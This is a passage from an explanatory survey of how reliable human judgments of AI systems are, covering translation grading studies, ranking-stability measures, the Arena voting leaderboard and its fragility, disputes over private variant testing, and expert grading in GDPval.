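The two separate groups of professionals agreed almost perfectly, although they used different methods. The choice of graders affected the system rankings more than the choice of form did. The crowd workers used the same form as the second group of professionals, but on Chinese their ranking had little in common with the professionals'.

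The official rankings are harder to interpret because they differ from MQM in several ways. For Chinese, crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation and didn't see the source. For German, the graders were researchers and translators. In both cases, graders rated different documents for different systems, and each segment got less than one usable rating on average. The low correlations therefore can't be attributed to the graders alone.

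One of the human translations into German was a deliberate paraphrase, with wording and sentence structure far from the obvious choices. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine, while the official evaluation ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert graders prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, adding more of these graders to the German crowd, which already had 276 members, won't correct the ranking, because they share the same preference.

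The professionals agreed on the order of the systems but not on how strict to be. For Chinese, the average penalty ranged from 3.50 points per segment for the most lenient grader to 6.27 for the harshest. The average penalties for the eight machine systems differed much less, from 5.03 to 5.85. Some of the difference between graders may come from the documents they received, but it doesn't come from which systems they graded, because each of them graded all ten.

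Given these figures, using separate panels would be risky. The most lenient grader's average penalty was 71% of the overall average. If that grader alone had scored the best machine system, its penalty would have been about 3.6 instead of 5.03, similar to the penalties for the two human translations (3.43 and 3.62).

### Three graders for every translation

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected a larger set of MQM ratings of systems from the 2022 WMT competition to find out which study designs give repeatable rankings. For each document, the same three professional translators graded every system's translation, which produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings.

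| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Graders | 7 | 6 |
| Tau between two graders, single documents | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Tau between two graders, all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Two graders put roughly a third of the system pairs in opposite orders on a single document, but only about 16% for German and 8% for Chinese over all the documents both had graded. Much of the disagreement about individual documents averages out, as it does across TREC topics, even though these systems' outputs don't share labels the way search results do.

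The Chinese graders agreed with each other less than the German graders did on single documents but more overall. Riley and colleagues conclude that the Chinese graders had similar views of the systems but rated individual documents more erratically. Part of the difference may come from how many documents the graders shared. Two Chinese graders who worked on the same documents had about 90 in common, while two German graders had about 26 or 52, so the Chinese averages covered more documents, which reduces noise.

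### Stable ranking probability

To compare study designs, Riley and colleagues needed a measure of how well a ranking repeats. They tried about a dozen, including average tau, and all favoured the same designs. They report one of these, stable ranking probability (SRP).

Take a set of studies that use the same design, and consider every ordered pair of them. A pair passes if every statistically significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. Then

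SRP = (ordered pairs of studies that pass)/(all ordered pairs of studies).

Suppose a first study finds systems A and B both significantly better than C, and ranks A above B by a small margin that isn't significant. The two studies pass if the second ranks the systems B, A, C, but fail if it ranks them A, C, B, because the first study found B significantly better than C. Tau is 0.33 in both cases, since each second ranking swaps one pair of neighbours.

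Riley and colleagues preferred SRP to tau because easily separated systems dominate tau, which therefore varied little between good and bad study designs. The weakest German system averaged 2.96 penalty points and the next weakest 1.78, so almost any study would rank the weakest one last. Three of the better systems were much closer, at 1.16, 1.17 and 1.18.

SRP is strict because it gives no partial credit. The 15 German systems form 105 pairs. If 80 of the differences were significant and each had an independent 99% chance of repeating, SRP would be only 0.45. But a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically, so a tiny study can look stable. Readers therefore also need to know how many significant differences a study found.

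### Assigning outputs to graders

Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of their real ratings, typically 250 studies for each design. They compared three ways of assigning translations to graders:

- One grader receives every system's translation of a document, one at a time. They call this "pseudo-side-by-side", and it is the crossed design that TREC uses.
- Each grader receives the same number of translations from every system, but possibly of different documents.
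- The study assigns translations at random, with no constraints.

The crossed design gave about twice the SRP of random assignment for German, and a large improvement for Chinese. Giving each grader equal numbers of outputs from every system also helped a lot, but generally less than the crossed design. This fits the variance model, since equal numbers even out a grader's general harshness but not extra strictness about particular documents.

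The study didn't include separate panels, which would probably do more damage than random assignment, where most graders see some work from every system.

### How to divide the work

Rankings were more stable in the German dataset when every grader did an equal share, but in the Chinese dataset they were more stable when the shares were very unequal. This matters in practice because many crowdsourcing platforms let fast workers do as much as they like.

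Riley and colleagues attribute the conflict to the pattern of agreement described above. Chinese graders who each see many documents produce much the same ranking, so one person can grade a large block, and it hardly matters which person. If three people divide the block, each sees fewer documents and produces a noisier ranking. The German graders' overall rankings differed more, so a study that uses only one of them may get a different result with a different grader.

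This explanation seems incomplete. In the variance model, dividing the work among more graders shouldn't make a ranking less stable, because document-level noise averages out regardless of who grades. The small number of ratings may also have favoured unequal shares. The Chinese documents came in two blocks with three graders each. If one person grades each block, only nine studies are possible for a given set of documents, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies will be identical and pass automatically.

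Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. This is sensible because nobody knows before a study starts whether the graders will share an overall view.

### Normalising the scores

Another way to deal with harsh graders is to adjust their scores afterwards. The usual adjustment is the z-score,

z = (score − the grader's mean)/(the standard deviation of the grader's scores).

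In Riley's simulations, normalizing each grader's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 helped most when items were poorly assigned to graders. It gave a clear gain with random assignment or very unequal workloads, and for Chinese it could make random assignment as stable as the crossed design. The gain was usually modest when the design was already good. Normalizing can still help there because, without it, a harsh grader's scores are larger numbers and count for more in the average.

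Normalising scores assumes that the graders judged comparable translations. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows the problem with a small example. If a grader's four scores out of 100 are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a translation that got 50 has a z-score of 0. If the four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. A system therefore gains from sharing a grader with bad systems, even if the grader is fair.

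WMT had made this more likely by changing how it handed out work. In the older procedure, a task of about 100 separate sentences included almost every system. From 2019, many tasks consisted of whole documents, and 100 segments often weren't enough to include every system. Knowles recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020 after removing some entries, which ideally shouldn't change the order of the rest. The table shows how many rankings changed.

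| Entries removed | Separate sentences (21 rankings) | Whole documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |

These counts include trivial swaps between systems that WMT regarded as tied. But the groups of statistically distinct systems also changed in 10 to 12 of the 25 document-based rankings, compared with 1 to 3 of the other 21.

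In one German ranking from 2020, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations, leaving those of two systems, AFRL and PROMT, unchanged. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead of PROMT, but dividing them by 2 put PROMT significantly ahead.

A ranking produced by a wrong procedure can still be correct. WMT declared VolcTrans significantly better than all other systems for Chinese to English in 2020, and Knowles found that this lead shrank or disappeared as the human scores fell. But Freitag's professionals also ranked VolcTrans first among the machine systems, with a penalty of 5.03 against 5.13 for the next system.

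Knowles suggests grading the same documents for every system, and possibly having every grader complete a common calibration set. Each grader's mean and standard deviation on that set would reflect their grading habits rather than which items they happened to be assigned. She thinks the idea needs testing, because graders may behave differently on the calibration set than on the rest of their work.

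### Fewer easy comparisons

WMT has since moved to professional graders. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems and used human graders for about half of the 30 language pairs. The graders both marked errors and gave an overall score for most of these pairs, and used MQM for two.

Human reference translations reached the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. In 2020, the professional raters in Freitag's study had ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The languages and texts were different, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress directly, but the large, easily detected gap between people and machines has clearly disappeared for many languages. Evaluations now depend more on differences between strong systems, where graders are least consistent.

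Automatic scoring wasn't a safe replacement for human grading. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but did considerably worse with human graders. WMT (2026) again plans to have people evaluate the systems in this year's competition.

### Seeing two translations together

In the pseudo-side-by-side design, a grader may read two systems' translations of the same document hours apart. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether showing the two translations together helps. They chose five pairs of systems of similar quality for each of two language pairs. Three professional translators graded each translation in three ways: with ordinary MQM, with MQM on two translations shown together, and by choosing the better of two.

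| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ordinary MQM | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Agreement, MQM on two together | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Agreement, choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Consistency on shared errors, ordinary MQM | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Consistency on shared errors, two together | 67.5% | 78.7% |

The first three rows give Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. It was low with every method. The last two rows show how consistently a grader marked an error that appeared in both translations, which improved greatly. A grader who sees one translation at a time may mark a mistake in system A's text and overlook the same mistake in system B's. Scholer and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency with duplicate documents at TREC, and assigning both texts to one person doesn't remove it.

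Song and colleagues found that all three methods gave stable system rankings, and they estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than MQM. But the same three people graded each translation under every method. The result therefore shows that a ranking can stay stable when the method changes, but it is little evidence of what happens when the graders change.

One Chinese-to-English grader marked far more errors than the others. Song and colleagues excluded every segment this person had graded, which removed 157 of the 377.

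### Grading conversations

For chat models there is less evidence of this kind. Public voting sites collect many more judgments, but nobody there controls who grades what.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents a dataset called UPHELD. Professional writers wrote conversations on everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. Nine language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5, wrote new versions of individual turns. Five annotators compared each version with the writer's original and graded its content, its style and whether it was a reasonable way to continue. This produced 30,715 sets of five judgments.

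The average kappa between annotators was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. That is well below the agreement in many evaluations with a correct answer, but we can't infer from it whether another five annotators would rank the models differently, and Subasic and colleagues don't report a test of this. The annotators gave the highest marks to a light rewording of the human turn and the lowest to a random reply, so they could at least separate the extremes.

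The instructions given to annotators deserve as much attention as their agreement. For example, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o. Subasic and colleagues examined 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. But the instructions told annotators to give at most 3 out of 5 for content to a reply that contained everything in the original but was wordier or more detailed, and listed excessive length as a reason to call a reply unreasonable. A new panel with the same instructions would probably put GPT-3.5 ahead again, but a panel that valued detail might not. Re-grading with the same rules can't show whether the ranking depends on those rules, just as TREC's re-judging experiments couldn't test the criterion for relevance.

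### Weighing graders instead of counting votes

When several people grade an answer, evaluators often keep only the majority label. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses the disagreement. It assumes that each answer has an unobserved true quality level, and it estimates how often each grader gives each label to answers of each level. An algorithm alternates between estimating the answers' quality and the graders' labeling patterns until the two are consistent. Each answer's credit is its expected quality, so an answer of uncertain quality gets partial credit.

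Suppose half of all answers are good. Two lenient graders pass 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and a strict grader passes 70% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The lenient graders pass an answer and the strict one fails it. If they err independently, the probability that the answer is good is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.42.

The majority vote would give the answer full credit, while this method gives it 0.42, because a pass from a lenient grader means little.

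Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of questions from 2023 for which 65 people had compared the answers of six models. Only 16.6% of the responses had unanimous labels. When the team ranked the models repeatedly using random subsets of the annotators, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.20 with the method and 0.26 with majority voting. Both gave the same ranking on the full data, so the improvement was small.

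On the smallest dataset, with 39 medical summaries and two annotators, the new method was less stable than majority voting, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 0.50. Two annotators who have graded a few dozen items don't provide enough data to estimate their habits. Two other datasets had only two systems each, and every method ranked those systems in the same order.

In simulations where 40% of the graders were adversarial, majority voting still put 98.8% of system pairs in the right order, compared with 99.8% for the new method. Modelling the graders therefore matters more for the scores of individual answers than for rankings. The method also can't detect a preference that all the graders share, because it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that correlated biases violate its assumptions.

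### When a second grader is worth the cost

An evaluator with a budget of 200 gradings per system could grade 200 items once or 100 items twice. Riley and colleagues compared these options across a range of budgets and found that one rating per item was consistently more stable in both languages.

Grading a new item reduces variance more than regrading an old one, because regrading reduces only the grader's noise, while a new item also reduces the effect of which items the study included. In the earlier worked example, the choice of prompts and the residual together contribute 0.020 to the variance of the difference between two systems when 200 prompts are graded once. If a second grading halves the residual, they contribute 0.030 when 100 prompts are graded twice.

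With 900 segment ratings per system, Freitag and colleagues also got more accurate rankings by grading three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by grading longer stretches of fewer documents. They estimated that an expected tau of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data requires 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where several systems had almost the same score. The Chinese test set had only 2,000 segments, so collecting 3,720 ratings per system with one rating per segment would have required more text.

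These comparisons treat new items as free, which is reasonable for news articles but not for prompts that a specialist has to write. Suppose a new prompt costs c, including the systems' answers, and one grader's reading of all those answers costs g. Standard sampling theory gives the best number of graders per prompt as

k = √[(c/g) × (variance from the grader)/(variance from the item)].

Here the grader variance is the part that a second grader's grading of the same answer would average out. If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs four times as much as a grading, the best number of graders per prompt is two. If prompts cost almost nothing, the formula gives a value below 1, and one grader is enough.

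Several graders per item are also worth having when the individual labels matter. UPHELD's five judgments per turn suit its main purpose of testing automatic metrics against human opinion turn by turn. Several graders would also help a developer find the specific questions a model fails. Bonagiri's simulations suggest that extra labels on the same items do little to improve a ranking. Going from three labels per item to nine raised the tau between the majority-vote ranking and the true order only from 0.985 to 1.000.

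Untrained graders may need more overlap, since Riley's recommendation is based on ratings by professional translators. Riley and colleagues cite Graham and colleagues, who concluded from a 2015 study of crowd workers that an accurate score for a single translation takes at least 15 ratings.

Evaluators can only measure differences between graders if some items are graded by more than one person. If every item has a single grader, evaluators can't tell a harsh grader from a difficult batch. A practical compromise is to give most items one grader each, who sees all the systems' outputs for that item, and to have everybody grade a small common set. When new graders arrive with a new model, they can grade the same set, including the old models' answers, so that evaluators can see how much stricter or more lenient they are before comparing scores.

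## Observed rankings from open preference voting

The largest collection of human judgments on language models comes from a website where anyone can vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. In January 2026 the company behind it shortened the name to Arena. *$100M in eight months*, a note to users by chief executive Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Voting is free, but AI developers pay the company to evaluate their models. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualized revenue from this service at $100 million.

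*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't vote for a favourite by name.

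### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is

1/(1 + exp(b − a)).

If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the best-fitting strengths make exp(a − b) equal to 60/40, so a − b is 0.405. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, A's lead over C is 0.81, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of beating C, although nobody has compared them. With many models, the strengths never match all the votes exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Arena displays the strengths on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so A's lead over B is about 70 points.

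A new model therefore doesn't have to be compared with every older one, but it does need votes on its own answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five additions to the text leaderboard on 25 September 2026, and visitors had to read new answers from all five.

### How the design differs from TREC's

| | TREC's classic search task | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 50 topics, the same for every system | Whatever visitors ask |
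| Judges | Assessors chosen by NIST | Visitors who choose to vote |
| Items | Documents with permanent identifiers | Two texts written for that vote |
| Systems that one judge compares on a question | All those in the pool | Two |
| Repeat judgments | Possible at any time, with the same documents | None in normal operation |

Some Arena prompts recur. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to one developer's models over several months, and removing duplicates cut the number by about a fifth. But the models write new answers each time, so even a repeated prompt gives voters a new item to judge.

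Like TREC's assessors, who usually wrote their own topics, Arena's voters write the prompts they judge and so know what the questions meant. Arena also has the advantage of many more prompts. A search evaluation with 50 topics can easily favour a system that happens to suit those 50, but this is much less likely with millions of votes on mostly different prompts. Arena more or less follows Riley and colleagues' advice for a fixed budget, which is to collect one rating on each of many items.

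The prompts still come from a particular group of users, and Singh and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented in it. They cite a count from one released sample of 33,000 conversations, which had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

### Harsh voters cancel out, but shared tastes don't

Each vote is a small crossed design in which one person compares two answers to the same prompt. A harsh voter or a hard prompt therefore shouldn't change which answer wins.

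Chen and colleagues came close to testing this directly, and found that people became much harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Of these votes, 17.1% were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

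Some of this rise could come from harder prompts. The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could control only for recorded features such as language and difficulty, and doing so hardly altered the trend. The rise also appeared, at 1.90 points a month, when they compared each voter's choices over time, treating each network address as one voter. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points, though there were few votes and few models then.

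The unchanged models can also be used to correct the absolute verdicts. Seventeen of 18 frequently judged models seemed to be getting worse, with an average rise in "both are bad" of 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change in pairs without the model being corrected, the average fell to 0.19. This correction works much like the common calibration set Knowles proposed for translation graders.

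Voters' tastes can put one model ahead of another that is equally accurate. Suppose one model writes longer answers, and 30% of voters always choose the longer answer while the rest choose at random. The model with longer answers wins 65% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 108 Elo points. Collecting ten times as many votes would give a more precise estimate of that lead but would not reduce it.

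Arena doesn't draw its voters at random from the people who use AI, so their tastes may lean in one direction instead of averaging out. A few voters also have a large influence on the results. In Chen's data, the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could delete to change the top-ranked model. Testing every subset of votes is infeasible, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but their search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

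In a released set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model, into first place. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

In both of the deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model. Each vote pulls on a model's strength in proportion to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its strength up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so it takes 19 expected wins to balance one upset.

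| Votes | Deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
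| MT-Bench, expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The expert-annotated votes were far more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because MT-Bench used experts and 80 carefully designed questions. The other results in the table make expertise alone a doubtful explanation, since MT-Bench was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge, and the basketball results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were almost as fragile as Arena's.

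The score gap between the top models probably matters more. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are easier to reverse when scores are close. MT-Bench had only six models, and Arena's top two were versions of the same model.

### Why narrow intervals don't prevent this

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary between random samples of votes. Huang and colleagues instead deleted the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and deleting votes this way will overturn a small lead however many votes there are.

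Suppose A beats B in 5,010 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval for A's share runs from 49.1% to 51.1%, or about 7 points either way on Arena's scale. The interval is narrow but includes 50%, and deleting 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. Now suppose A wins 502,000 of a million votes. The interval is 50.1% to 50.3%, so A's lead is statistically clear, but deleting 4,001 of its wins, or 0.4% of the votes, still reverses the order. More votes shrink the interval but don't change the fraction that must be deleted to reverse the order, which depends only on the percentage margin.

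The result means that first place on Arena can depend on a couple of odd votes, which matters when some voters are careless or dishonest. It doesn't mean that the ranking is mostly noise, because losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. Arena also publishes ranks based on the ends of the confidence intervals, which treat close models as tied. These ranks were fragile too, and in some arenas the sole leader lost that status after a few votes were deleted.

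The intervals may also be too narrow if they treat votes as independent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the variance of the votes in the 2023–2024 log was 1.71 times what their fitted model would predict from chance alone. Allowing for that would widen an interval by about 30%.

Small leads are now normal. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) noted in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that on 4 May only 50 points separated the top 50 models. By the formula, the first would beat the fiftieth in about 57% of votes. They give 53%, which doesn't fit a 50-point gap.

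### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is about which scores reach the Arena leaderboard. A developer could test many variants under code names and release the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena.

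The highest of several scores is too high on average, even when all the variants are identical. If 27 identical variants each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. With two variants, it will be about 6 points too high.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the live site twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

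The operators disputed much of this in a detailed reply. Arena pointed out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best of several scores gains from noise of this size. Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper. The simulated gain from private testing is given as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, a figure that Singh and colleagues chose themselves.

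Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 tested variants raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, the developer also finds the one that Arena's voters like best. New votes won't remove that part of the gain, because the voters do prefer that model. Whether other people would also find it better depends on how closely their tastes match those of Arena's voters.

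On fairness, Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it published scores only for models that became publicly available. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first public responses didn't address the practice of picking the best variant. Arena promised a partial remedy in its longer reply. If a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

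### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Showing a model more often makes its score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. The larger concern is that its developer sees more of the prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. A language model compared their answers to 500 Arena prompts with those of a fixed opponent, and the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena fairly replied that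 the experiment didn't test the models on its live leaderboard. The results still suggest that developers can fit a model to Arena's prompts, much as the search field may have fitted its systems to the 2019 assessors.

Retiring a model can make its score hard to compare with later ones, much as scores from separate panels are hard to compare. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the main task changed halfway through, and retiring one model at that point gave a different final ranking from keeping all four. An old score and a new one can therefore be on the same scale but come from different kinds of questions.

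### Style and voter groups

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) measures how presentation relates to votes on compar:IA, a French site with a similar design. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into one of about 55 to 45. After adjustment for length and language, the figure was 11.0%. Some of this association may arise because better models also use more bold text. Adjusting the French ranking for formatting brought it slightly closer to four LMArena rankings, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

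Surge AI makes a much stronger complaint. It re-examined 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and concluded that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Surge sells expert labelling, a competing product, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The disagreement also doesn't establish who was wrong, particularly when the answers are close in quality. By contrast, Bakshi and colleagues credit Arena's founders with showing that its votes agree with expert judgment.

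Groups of voters can want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of people who value safety and people who value warmth, and argues that there may be no single quality score that explains both groups' votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports considerable differences between groups in LMArena data, including pairs of models that two groups rank in opposite orders.

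Moondra and colleagues found large differences by language in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. Some language groups may have had as few as 50 votes, so chance could explain part of the differences, although random groups of votes gave less extreme results.

They also report that about 72% of the votes that picked a winner cancel out, because another voter chose the other model in the same pair (their abstract says nearly two thirds). This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups than it sounds. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, then 72 of the 100 votes cancel, and voters with identical tastes could easily produce that split if each model is better on some prompts.

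### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each model then beats one rival with two thirds of the votes and loses to the other by the same margin. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, so the scores don't show that the voters had strong opinions.

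Collecting more votes between two answers may not reveal hidden types of voter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such comparisons can't identify these types, and that people would have to rank at least three answers.

Cycles don't seem to matter much for Arena's overall ranking. Bakshi and colleagues report that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than a single score per model. Using 1.8 million votes, they also found that closely related models are easier to tell apart than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was typically 1.37 times as large as predicted, enough to turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the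 order of the leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one would do better to count the direct votes between them.

### What repeated judgments would add

Arena's ranking is good evidence of which models its visitors prefer on the prompts they bring, except for near-ties and scores that a developer has selected. But it doesn't show how much the order of the models depends on who voted. Each pair of answers gets only one vote, so a surprising result could come from an unusual taste, a careless click or an unusually poor answer, and the data don't show which. Comparing rankings from two different months, for instance by stable ranking probability, doesn't solve this, because the prompts, voters and answers have all changed.

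Much of the data needed for a better test already exists. Bakshi and colleagues used a public release of 135,634 votes from 2025 that includes both answers for each vote. Researchers could show several thousand of these pairs to new voters, have several people judge each pair, and recalculate the ranking from their votes. If they also recorded who the voters were, they could see which preferences are widely shared and which are specific to Arena's regular voters. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest continuing to show voters a fixed set of prompts and answers, so that any change in the votes could come only from the voters.

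However, the new voters would be judging somebody else's prompt, so some of their disagreement with the original votes would come from guessing what the first visitor wanted. Parry and colleagues' annotators disagreed partly for the same reason, since they had to interpret short queries without a narrative.

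## Expert graders on professional and medical tasks

A visitor to a voting site can't easily tell whether a spreadsheet applies the right accounting rule or whether a suggested dose is safe, so AI developers pay people with the relevant training to grade such work. OpenAI published two evaluations in 2025 that use such experts. In GDPval, experts grade the models' work, while in HealthBench, physicians write the grading criteria and a language model applies them.

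### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files, and the result is a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

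OpenAI tested seven models on 220 of the tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the models' work against a human professional's. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three different experts graded each one, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report the total number of graders, but three for each of 44 occupations would already be 132 people.

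The grading was only partly blind. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the human's or better. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described GPT-5 as a close second. Patwardhan and colleagues also report outright win rates for OpenAI's own models of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

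### What 71% agreement implies

Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

This measure does not correct for chance. If a model wins half its comparisons and never ties, two experts who voted at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time. If it wins only 10%, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement was highest for the weakest models, and chance must account for part of that. Agreement was lower for the best models, so the average of 70.8% is a poor guide to how well experts agree about them.

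Patwardhan and colleagues came closest to a re-judging experiment when they showed other experts the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of the new ratings, the experts judged the model's work better than the human's. In about 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest they found it usable but weaker than the human's.

These figures don't show whether the ranking is stable. For example, suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, and a second panel reverses 14 of its 60 losses, or 23%.

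| Second panel also reverses | Agreement between the panels | Wins, first panel | Wins, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 40 wins | 72% | 40 | 40 |
| None of the wins | 86% | 40 | 54 |

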